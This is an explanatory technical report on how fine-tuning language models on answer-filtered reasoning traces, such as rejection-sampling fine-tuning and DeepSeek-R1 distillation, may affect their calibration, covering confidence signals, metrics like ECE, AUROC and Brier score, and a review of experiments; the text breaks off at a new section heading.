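# Calibration of language models fine-tuned on filtered reasoning traces

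## How models are trained on filtered reasoning traces and how their confidence is measured

A language model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. A very accurate model can still be badly calibrated. Calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to act on an answer, check it or discard it. Many models used for mathematics, programming and science learned their skills from worked solutions whose final answers had passed a check. It is unclear how well these models' confidence tracks their accuracy, especially on questions that are hard, unfamiliar or impossible to answer.

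A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao et al., 2025) describes the format as a question, reasoning steps and an answer, and notes that traces written by people are prohibitively expensive to collect. Developers therefore have models write them. Since models make mistakes, developers usually keep only the traces whose final answer matches a known one. The traces may come from the model being trained, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), or from a stronger model, a method called trace distillation.

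### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RFT needs a set of questions with known answers and a model that can already solve some of them. It has four steps.

1. Sample K solutions to each question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Compare each final answer with the known one and discard the solutions that got it wrong.
3. Remove near-duplicates, so that one common way of solving a question does not crowd out the others.
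4. Fine-tune on the rest, that is, adjust the weights so that each next token of the surviving traces becomes more probable.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name and the standard version of rejection sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They used Meta's LLaMA models and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They first fine-tuned each model on the solutions that come with the training questions, then sampled 100 new solutions per question from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). They dropped every solution that had a wrong answer or in which a Python check found a miscalculated equation. To remove duplicates, they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. Finally, they fine-tuned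 the original pretrained checkpoint, rather than the model that had generated the new solutions, on the original and new solutions together.

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, an average of 53.3 of the 100 samples per question were correct, but only 5.25 were distinct. Its accuracy on the GSM8K test questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model averaged 88.7 correct samples per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The larger model had learned the training questions so well that it kept writing the same solution. Pooling samples from several models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3%. Variety among the correct traces therefore mattered more than their number.

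Later work varies the RFT method. For a baseline in *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) have the model write 16 solutions per question and add one correct solution, chosen at random, to the training set. Training maximises log p(r | x), the log-probability of a surviving trace r, including its final answer, given the question x. One model labelled RFT may therefore have been trained on one trace per question and another on a dozen.

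In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and had it attempt every training question. They fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right answer, had the fine-tuned model attempt the questions again, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

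Questions that the model fails never enter the training data in this loop, so Zelikman and colleagues added a step that they call rationalization. When the model fails a question, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a justification for it. One of their examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the justification leads to the right answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, so it reads as though the model had found the answer unaided. These traces are odd training data for confidence because they reach the right answer fluently on questions that the model had just got wrong. With rationalization, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly.

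STaR also makes the link to reinforcement learning explicit. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the gradient of the expected reward J is

$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

where x is the question, r̂ the sampled trace, ŷ the answer it ends in and y the known answer. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum. That is exactly what the filter does. STaR approximates this gradient by taking the model's single most probable attempt at each question and by making several updates on the same batch of data.

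*Beyond Human Data* (2023) presents the loop, which it calls ReST-EM, as a form of expectation-maximization (EM). EM is an older statistical algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model to the estimates. Each round starts with a Generate step, in which a frozen copy of the model from the previous round samples solutions. An Improve step then fits the model to the collected data. Separating sampling from training makes ReST-EM easier to run on large models than ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the model continuously and always samples from the newest version.

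### Distillation and the DeepSeek-R1 students

Some papers use "rejection fine-tuning" (RFT) for what this report calls trace distillation. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), for example, defines RFT with a teacher such as GPT-4 writing the responses. Both methods use the same filter, but in RFT as this report uses the term, a model trains on solutions it could already produce, while a distilled student imitates another model's reasoning, phrasing and expressions of doubt or certainty.

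The Chinese company DeepSeek released the best-known distilled models in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how it made them. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, learned largely through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. After the first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek had that stage's checkpoint write several responses to each of a large set of prompts and kept only the correct ones. It checked many of the answers with fixed rules. For some of the others, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the response was correct by comparing it with the reference answer. To keep the traces readable, DeepSeek also removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks.

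About 600,000 reasoning samples remained after filtering. DeepSeek added about 200,000 others for tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, some of them taken from the data it had used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-AI reports that human annotators verified the accuracy of outputs in this second group. The full set has 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 177,812 of general material, and just over 20,000 in science and logic together. Anything the students learned about when to be confident therefore came mostly from mathematics and code. A mathematics sample averages about 6,100 tokens and a general one about 1,400.

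DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on this set, for two to three passes each, and did no reinforcement learning on them afterwards. They are convenient to study because no later training obscures the effect of the traces. The table lists each student's starting checkpoint and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), first as the average for a single attempt and then for the most common answer among 64 attempts.

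| Student | Starting checkpoint | Type | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 70.0% | 86.7% |

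A base checkpoint has only been pretrained, while an instruct model has also had instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests and converse. Five of the six students were base checkpoints before they were fine-tuned on the traces. The sixth, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, was an instruct model, so it may have already learned habits of hedging or refusing.

The public DeepSeek-R1, when used as a comparison for the students, is closely related to the model that generated their reasoning traces but may not be the same one. DeepSeek-AI states in one place that DeepSeek-R1 generated the 800,000 samples, but where it describes the data, it says the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first reinforcement-learning stage. The intermediate model that fits this description scored 74.0% on the same AIME problems, against 79.8% for the finished DeepSeek-R1. To make the finished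 model, DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base checkpoint on the same curated set it used for the students, then ran a last round of reinforcement learning.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still treats fine-tuning on verified traces and distillation as one of the main families of open reasoning models, alongside reinforcement learning, inference-time controls, and merging several models' weights.

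### Three signals of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways, which can give different results for the same answer.

Answer-token probability comes from the model's output layer. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and a researcher reads off the value where the answer stands. For a multiple-choice question that is the probability of one letter. A longer answer may span several tokens, and then one can multiply their probabilities or take the geometric mean. The rule matters, since three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 by the first method and 0.9 by the second. In a reasoning model the answer also follows a trace, so the reading depends on the trace that the model happened to write. Zelikman and colleagues write the overall probability of an answer as a sum over all possible traces:

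$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r)$$

Confidence measured after one trace gives only the last factor, p(a | x, r), for that trace. The answer may have been largely determined well before the trace ended. Ji and colleagues restarted generation 32 times from successive points in traces by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On traces that ended correctly, restarts from the beginning reached the right answer 54.2% of the time, and restarts after 512 tokens did so 96.2% of the time. On traces that ended wrongly, restarts from later points succeeded less often. A high probability on the answer token may therefore mean little more than that the answer follows from the preceding text, including any mistakes in it.

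Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a probability or a phrase of certainty that the model writes in its output, such as "85%" or "almost certain". The researcher asks for it in the same prompt as the question or in a follow-up. Before scoring phrases, the researcher must choose how to convert them to numbers. Stated confidence works through any chat interface, including those that hide token probabilities. Because it is ordinary generated text, fine-tuning on traces can alter it directly. A filter that checks only final answers does not test whether the remarks about certainty in a trace were justified.

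Agreement is the share of repeated samples on one question that give the same final answer. Hariri and colleagues split each output into a trace and an answer, set aside the outputs from which no answer can be read, and compute

$$\hat q(a\mid x)=\frac{\text{number of samples with answer } a}{\text{number of samples with a readable answer}}$$

If seven of ten samples answer 42, two answer 36 and one hits the length limit before reaching an answer, agreement on 42 is 7/9, or 0.78. Counting the failed sample in the denominator would lower it to 0.70, so papers on models that write long traces should state which rule they follow. Agreement estimates p(a | x), the answer's probability summed over traces, under the sampling settings used. A lower temperature makes the samples more alike and so raises agreement, whether or not the answers improve. Measuring agreement also takes a lot of compute,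 since each question requires K full traces, and with ten readable samples the estimate can change only in steps of 0.1.

Answer-token probability and agreement across traces can differ widely. A model might write ten traces that end in five different answers, two traces for each, with an answer-token probability of 0.99 in every trace. Agreement would then be only 0.2. Each trace nearly determines its answer, so the uncertainty is in which trace the model will write.

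### Scoring confidence against accuracy

With a confidence value and a right-or-wrong mark for each of n answers, the most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, say ten bins of equal width, and in each bin compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

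Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 at 0.9 confidence, of which 40 are right, and 40 at 0.6 confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 40/60, or 0.667, so the gap is 0.233. Accuracy in the lower bin is 24/40, or 0.6, so there is no gap. ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.14. Average confidence (0.78) exceeds overall accuracy (0.64) by the same 0.14, so all of the error is overconfidence. ECE alone does not show the direction of the error because it uses the absolute value of each gap.

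If the same model gave every answer a confidence of 0.64, all 100 answers would fall into one bin, average confidence would equal accuracy, and ECE would be zero. But these values couldn't be used to choose which answers to check, because right and wrong answers would have the same confidence. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence values help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

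The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving them all or compressing them into the range from 0.95 to 0.99 leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, a simple rescaling fitted on held-out questions can fix a poor ECE but cannot raise AUROC.

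The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The table below shows the three measures for the model from the example, for a constant confidence of 0.64, and for an invented model that has the same 64 right answers but gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one.

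| Confidence values | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example | 0.14 | 0.262 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.230 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.34 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

The constant has the best ECE and Brier score of the three but the worst AUROC. The invented model is grossly overconfident, yet it gives every correct answer a higher confidence than any incorrect one. A paper that reports only one of these metrics can therefore support claims only about the property that metric measures.

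Small test sets make ECE noisy, a problem for reasoning models because the hardest benchmarks are short. A year's AIME has 30 problems. Split evenly over ten bins, that is three answers per bin, so the accuracy in each bin can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.5 on all three answers in a bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy there will still be at least 0.17. With so few questions, ECE is too high on average, and small differences between models mean little.

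### The choice of comparison

Without a baseline, an ECE of 0.14 doesn't show how training affected calibration. For a model fine-tuned on filtered traces, the baseline could be the base checkpoint, the instruct model made from the same base, or the teacher.

The choice of comparison model already affects accuracy results. *LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that share the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B base. On GSM8K, the base checkpoint solved 42.5% of the problems, the instruct model 84.8% and the DeepSeek-R1 student 75.2%. Training on traces therefore appears to raise accuracy by 33 points when the student is compared with the base checkpoint, and to lower it by 10 when the student is compared with the instruct model. The choice also affects calibration results, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy. If all three models gave every answer a confidence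 of 0.9, the base checkpoint would be overconfident by 47.5 points, the student by 14.8 and the instruct model by 5.2. Traces would then seem to improve calibration relative to the base checkpoint and harm it relative to the instruct model, even though all three models were equally confident.

These accuracy figures also depend on the test procedure. Wang and colleagues report 54.2% for the same student on MATH, a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek-AI reports 83.9% on a 500-problem selection from it, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but a tighter length limit in the first could explain much of the gap, since a trace that hits the limit never reaches an answer and is marked wrong. Any such limit would make a student that writes long traces look more overconfident than it is.

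The base checkpoint is the natural reference for measuring the effect of training on the traces, at least for the five DeepSeek students that started from one. But a base checkpoint has not been trained to follow requests and may not give a percentage when prompted for one, so answer-token probability and agreement are easier to compare than stated confidence.

Most studies compare the student with the instruct model, which is what a user would otherwise have chosen. But a student that started from the base model never went through instruction tuning, so the two models differ both in the traces the student received and in the instruction data the instruct model received. The proper counterpart of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which shares its mathematical pretraining, rather than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student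 started from the instruct model itself, so those two models differ only in the training on traces.

Comparing a student with its teacher can show how much of the teacher's calibration the student acquired along with its style, but a difference in size confounds the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and its smallest student has 1.5 billion, so the student may reproduce the teacher's tone of certainty on problems it is far less likely to solve. In RFT, the model that wrote the traces is the same size as the student, or nearly so, and the comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of the filter.

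## What discarding wrong answers does to the training data

The argument that filtering makes a model overconfident has four premises. First, fine-tuning makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. Second, filtering leaves only right answers in that data. Third, filtering removes most of the traces on questions that are hard for the model. Fourth, the certainty a model learns from this data carries over to new questions better than the accuracy does.

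### Fitting probabilities to the training data

Fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log π(y | x) over the training examples, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, rewrite this loss to explain why it should produce calibrated models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{data}}}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]=D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)+\text{const}$$

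The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data, and it is zero only when the two match. Suppose the model can't tell questions of some kind apart, and 70% of those in the training data have the answer A. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, and the model will be calibrated on new questions of that kind too. Xie and colleagues add the condition that the training data must be representative of the task.

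Pretraining seems to come close to meeting it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that pretrained models' next-token probabilities are generally well calibrated and that later training makes their calibration significantly worse. That later training usually combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the decline can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone.

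Filtering makes the training data unrepresentative of the model's attempts. If a model answers 60% of its questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, the training set includes none of the incorrect attempts. Filtering also removes replies of "I don't know", because they never match the known answer.

### The filtered distribution

Take one question x with known answer y, and let p be the probability that a sampled solution ends in y. The model's distribution over traces r and answers a is π(r, a | x). Filtering sets the probability of every wrong answer to zero and divides the rest by p so that the total is 1 again:

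$$\pi^{*}(r,a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(r,a\mid x)\,\mathbb{1}(a=y)}{p}$$

After filtering, the right answer has probability 1, summed over traces. A model that fitted this target perfectly would give the right answer every time, whether it had previously solved the question in 90% of attempts or in 10%. The filtered data do not record this original success rate, p. The KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the original one is log(1/p), which is 0.11 for p = 0.9 and about 22 times larger, 2.30, for p = 0.1.

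The filter also changes how often a given approach is followed by the right answer. Suppose a model takes a sound approach to a question in 10% of attempts and a flawed one in the rest. The sound approach leads to the right answer 70% of the time and the flawed one reaches it by luck one time in thirty, so the model succeeds in 10% of attempts overall. In the filtered data, 70% of the traces take the sound approach and 30% the flawed one, down from 90%. Every trace of either kind ends in the right answer, so the remaining flawed reasoning looks entirely reliable.

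A model that fits its training questions perfectly is well calibrated on them, because it gives the right answer a probability of 1 and is right every time. It becomes overconfident on new questions if its confidence there rises more than its accuracy. Fine-tuned models can be far more accurate on their training questions than on others, as Yuan and colleagues' 33-billion-parameter LLaMA was on GSM8K.

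Ordinary labelled data also contain only right answers, and by Xie and colleagues' argument, training on them should improve calibration. Filtered traces differ because a question enters the data only if the model happened to sample its right answer. For example, a model might face 1,000 questions that it can't tell apart, of which 700 have the answer A and 300 the answer B. If it gives A a probability of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated. When it samples one solution per question, it will answer A on about 490 of the A questions and B on about 90 of the B questions. The filter keeps these 580 traces, and 84% of them end in A. A model that fits them gives A a probability of 0.84, although A is still right only 70% of the time. If this model then generates the traces for a second round, the probability rises to 0.93.

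This example doesn't depend on memorization or poor generalization, so it is the clearest case of the filter itself causing miscalibration. The effect depends on how many samples the developer draws. If the developer draws many samples per question and keeps one correct trace for each, almost all 1,000 questions remain in the training data, 70% of the kept traces end in A, and the model stays calibrated.

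In trace distillation, p is the teacher's success rate. If a teacher solves a question 80% of the time, training on its unfiltered traces pushes the student towards a probability of 0.8 for the right answer, and filtering raises this target to 1. A student that solves the question 10% of the time is far from both targets, so most of the push towards certainty comes from imitating a stronger model rather than from filtering.

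### Which questions survive

With K samples, a question stays in the training set if at least one of them is correct, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{K}$$

With K = 4 samples per question, a question that the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.9 is almost certain to stay in the training data, while one with p = 0.1 stays 34% of the time. Hard questions that stay also contribute fewer traces, since the expected number of correct samples is Kp.

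Suppose a developer draws four samples for each of 1,000 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 10% chance on the other half. Discarding wrong answers leaves 1,800 traces from the easy questions and 200 from the hard ones, so 90% of the training data comes from easy questions. If each trace ends with a stated confidence of 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones, the average confidence is 0.75 over all 4,000 samples and 0.87 over the 2,000 kept traces. Filtering alone causes this rise, since the model's confidence on each question stays the same.

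The size of the effect depends on the sampling rules. The table gives expected values for the same 1,000 questions.

| Samples per question | Traces kept per question | Easy traces | Hard traces | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all correct ones | 1,800 | 200 | 0.87 |
| 16 | all correct ones | 7,200 | 800 | 0.87 |
| 4 | at most one | 500 | 172 | 0.82 |
| 16 | at most one | 500 | 407 | 0.77 |
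| 100 | at most one | 500 | 500 | 0.75 |

If the developer keeps every correct trace, drawing more samples doesn't reduce the overrepresentation of easy questions, because the number of traces for easy and hard questions grows in the same proportion. Capping the number of traces per question reduces the imbalance, and combining a cap with many samples removes it. Yuan and colleagues' version of RFT removes duplicates, which works partly like a cap because easy questions tend to produce many near-identical solutions.

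A higher average confidence matters only if the student learns the average. A student that learned to state 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones would be no more confident than the model that wrote the traces. But it has 1,800 examples of the higher value and only 200 of the lower one, and it must infer from the question which value applies.

Real datasets show the same selection of questions. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a part of MetaMathQA, a synthetic training set, that came from rejection sampling on the training questions of MATH. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels is also the largest, but rejection sampling had lost more than half of the questions at that level, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of the samples. Most of the lost questions were probably solvable with more attempts, because DeepSeekMath models eventually answered over 99% of a 500-problem selection from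 the MATH test set correctly.

In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the wrong answers that filtering discards. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to questions in DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. Almost all of the model's answers were right on about 40% of the questions and wrong on about 18%. Wrong answers tended to be more varied on questions with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.55), but exceptions included questions on which the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time.

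Such repeated errors matter for calibration because the samples agree strongly on a wrong answer. Training on a correct sample shifts some probability away from the favoured error, but if no sample is correct, filtering removes the question and the data contain nothing to correct the mistake. Deng and colleagues drew 16 samples per question for their training sets and dropped every question without a correct one.

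Some developers counter this selection by sampling more on hard questions. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a scheme that makes, for example, two attempts at every problem, ten more at those still unsolved and 100 more at any that remain. A question with p = 0.01 would stay in the data only 4% of the time with four attempts, but 68% of the time with this schedule. However, the extra traces come from questions the model nearly always fails. On these questions, the filtered target is furthest from the model's actual success rate, and a correct answer is more likely to be the result of luck.

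### Confidence in the traces that remain

The argument so far applies most directly to answer-token probability and agreement, since fine-tuning acts on the probabilities behind both. It applies less directly to stated confidence, because most trace sets don't include confidence statements. If a student trained on traces without them states 95% where it used to state 80%, it has generalized from something else in the data, such as the tone of the traces. The arithmetic of filtering doesn't predict the direction or size of that change.

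Even where traces contain stated confidence, filtering may barely change its average. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics training questions. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the values clustered at a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers. In the earlier example, filtering raised the average because the model stated a much lower confidence on hard questions. If it had stated 0.9 on both halves, the average would have stayed at 0.9.

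The same paper proposes CalibSFT, a method that keeps the wrong answers and uses them to teach confidence. It samples 50 responses per question and replaces the confidence in each with a target, by default the average of the question's success rate and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 10% of the time, the target is 0.55 for a right response and 0.05 for a wrong one. Over all 50 responses, the targets average 0.10, which matches the success rate. If a developer discarded the wrong responses, the student would train only on the 0.55 target. CalibSFT avoids this by training on the confidence in every response but on the reasoning and answer only in the correct ones.

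The loss occurs because each response's confidence target depends on whether that response is correct. If the target were only the model's success rate on the question, every response to a question with a 10% success rate would have a target of 0.10, and training on the correct responses would still teach that value after filtering. Filtering therefore needn't distort the stated confidence on questions that remain in the data, provided that confidence was set from all the samples before filtering.

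Wang, Luo and colleagues also found that 61% of their targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions in all of its attempts or in none. Filtering drops a question entirely when all 50 responses are wrong and leaves it unchanged when all 50 are correct. For data like these, which questions remain may matter more than how filtering changes the probabilities within each question.

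A trace that reaches the correct answer isn't necessarily confident. A filter on final answers keeps traces in which the model hesitates, tries something that fails and starts again, as long as the last attempt succeeds. These passages could teach a student model to express doubt, but they could equally teach it that doubt is always followed by success, because the filter has removed the traces in which doubt was followed by failure.

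### Training on filtered and unfiltered traces

A direct test would be to fine-tune the same model once on filtered traces and once on an equal number of unfiltered ones, then compare calibration. Researchers have run several experiments of roughly this design, but almost all measured accuracy rather than calibration.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-controlled experiment, run while building an open reasoning dataset. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. The researchers applied a filter, drew 31,600 of the surviving examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

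| Filter on the answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 41.9% |
| Random half | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 41.1% |
| Non-English answers removed | 41.1% |
| Verification by a GPT model | 40.0% |
| Long paragraphs removed | 38.0% |

Verification did slightly worse than discarding half of the answers at random, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points on each figure. In code and science, no filter clearly beat keeping every answer either, and Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe. One explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 was right so often that verification removed little except variety and hard questions. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trains models on questions about images, similarly found that filtering its distilled traces by difficulty or length lowered performance. It attributes the drop to lost variety, so its final recipe keeps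 all 583,000 traces.

These findings affect how to interpret results for the OpenThinker models, which Guha and colleagues trained on successive versions of their data. The traces used to train the first version, OpenThinker-7B, were filtered by answer matching or unit tests, but those used for OpenThinker3-7B were not. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the later dataset is also ten times larger and uses a different teacher, QwQ-32B. Measuring the calibration of the "random half" and "verification" models would be far more informative.

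TrajFusion, a method from Deng and colleagues, keeps some of the wrong attempts. Each training example contains one or more wrong solutions, each followed by a short prompt to reflect, and then a correct solution. Examples include more wrong solutions when the model fails often and in different ways. DeepSeekMath-7B trained on about 100,000 of these examples averaged 52.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% when trained with ordinary RFT on the same questions. LLaMA3-8B gained about 3 points. Because every example ends in a right answer, the student gets practice in abandoning mistakes but sees no final answers that warrant low confidence. Deng and colleagues did not measure calibration.

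Hyun, Yoon and colleagues (2025) claim in *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-Aware Rejection Sampling* that filtering improved calibration. Their task is to predict the efficiency of a light-emitting device, as a percentage, from the recipe for making it. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, generated up to 12 traces per recipe. The filter accepted the first trace whose prediction was physically possible and within one percentage point of the laboratory measurement. It dropped the roughly 20% of recipes for which no trace qualified. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the accepted traces.

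| Training traces | Number | Mean error (points) | Physically impossible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, unfiltered | 10,000 | 2.00 | 35.8% |
| All 12 attempts, unfiltered | 120,000 | 1.98 | 36.6% |
| Filtered | 7,980 | 1.81 | 27.7% |

In a further experiment with a fixed number of traces, raising the share that met the one-point tolerance steadily lowered the error. Filtering helped here, unlike in OpenThoughts, perhaps because the teacher's unfiltered predictions were off by more than 2 points on average, so there were more bad traces to remove. But "calibration" in this paper means how close the predictions are to the measurements and whether they respect physical limits. The experiment is evidence only about accuracy, because Hyun and colleagues didn't collect a confidence value or compute ECE. At test time they used the median of five sampled predictions per recipe,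 but they didn't report the spread, which could have served as a measure of confidence.

Xie and colleagues did measure confidence, and their result goes against the argument. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on data that included its own correct traces. Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Training on the same data with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or DPO, a preference method, made confidence less reliable.

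Training on correct traces is therefore compatible with good calibration, but this experiment can't isolate their effect. Four of the seven tasks are classification tasks, where confidence is the probability of a label and the filtered traces play no part. On the other three, confidence is the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, and the training data included examples of this question. These examples presumably included wrong answers, since otherwise "Yes" would always have been the correct reply. If so, the model learned its confidence from examples that included wrong answers, which filtering removes from the traces.

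### An audit of medical distillation

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration before and after training on filtered traces and also checked the traces for factual errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solutions to the training questions of MedQA, a multiple-choice test based on the US medical licensing exam. The researchers kept the solutions with the right answer and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They sampled 64 solutions to each of the 1,273 test questions from the original and the fine-tuned model. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step of one solution per question.

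| Measure | Original | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single most probable solution | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, majority of 64 samples | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| ECE | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.106 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

Jiang and colleagues do not define the confidence value used to compute the ECE and Brier score. It is probably agreement among the model's answers, since they collected 64 answers per question and analysed the share that went to each option. Their scores therefore cannot be treated as an established result about the confidence a model states.

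On the 951 questions where the right option already had the most votes, its share fell by 2.2 percentage points after distillation. On the 196 where it had come second, its share rose by 28 points, and it took the lead in 123. These changes fit poorly with the idea that filtered traces make a model more certain of everything. Majority accuracy rose by 9.7 points overall, almost exactly the size of the original ECE. If the original model was overconfident, its accuracy may have caught up with its confidence, which changed little.

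The distilled model also settled on its answers later. Jiang and colleagues cut traces short at successive steps and measured the probability of the option the model eventually chose. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. Its lowest value during the trace averaged 0.69 in the original model and 0.49 in the distilled one. The share of steps that corrected or reconsidered earlier reasoning rose slightly, from 6.8% to 8.2%, so filtering had not removed backtracking from the distilled model.

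This is the most direct evidence against the overconfidence argument, but it comes from one student model tested on four-option questions from the same exam as its training data. The argument is mainly about questions unlike those that survived the filter. On MedMCQA, a different medical test, distillation did not improve accuracy (59.6% before and 59.4% after), but Jiang and colleagues report ECE only for MedQA. They also did not train a student on unfiltered traces, so they can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of imitating DeepSeek-V3.2.

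The error rates for the steps depend on the judge, but every judge found an increase, as did a clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. A second model, GLM-4-32B, gave rates of 9.7% before and 17.3% after, though it gave no verdict on most steps. Error rates also rose for larger Qwen3 students and for Llama-3.1-8B. There was no increase for Mistral-7B, a weaker student whose steps improved, or on ARC-Challenge, a school science test with short explanations.

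Filtering by final answer doesn't remove errors in the reasoning steps. On the 784 questions where both models' audited solutions ended in the right option, 22.1% of the original model's steps and 37.5% of the distilled model's steps were wrong. A developer who filtered the distilled model's traces this way and trained another student on them would pass on many of these errors.

Jiang and colleagues' overall measure of hedging, the use of words such as "may" and "likely", was 0.40 before distillation and 0.42 after, even though the error rate rose by almost 20 points. Hedging within a trace was still informative. In both models, steps with hedges were 23 to 25 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps without them.

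## The probability a model gives its answer token after reasoning

When a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, its answer token usually has a probability close to 1, even if the answer is wrong. This probability is conditional on the one trace the model wrote, so it leaves out the variation among other traces the model might have written for the same question. Most of the uncertainty can come from that variation.

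### One trace and the average over traces

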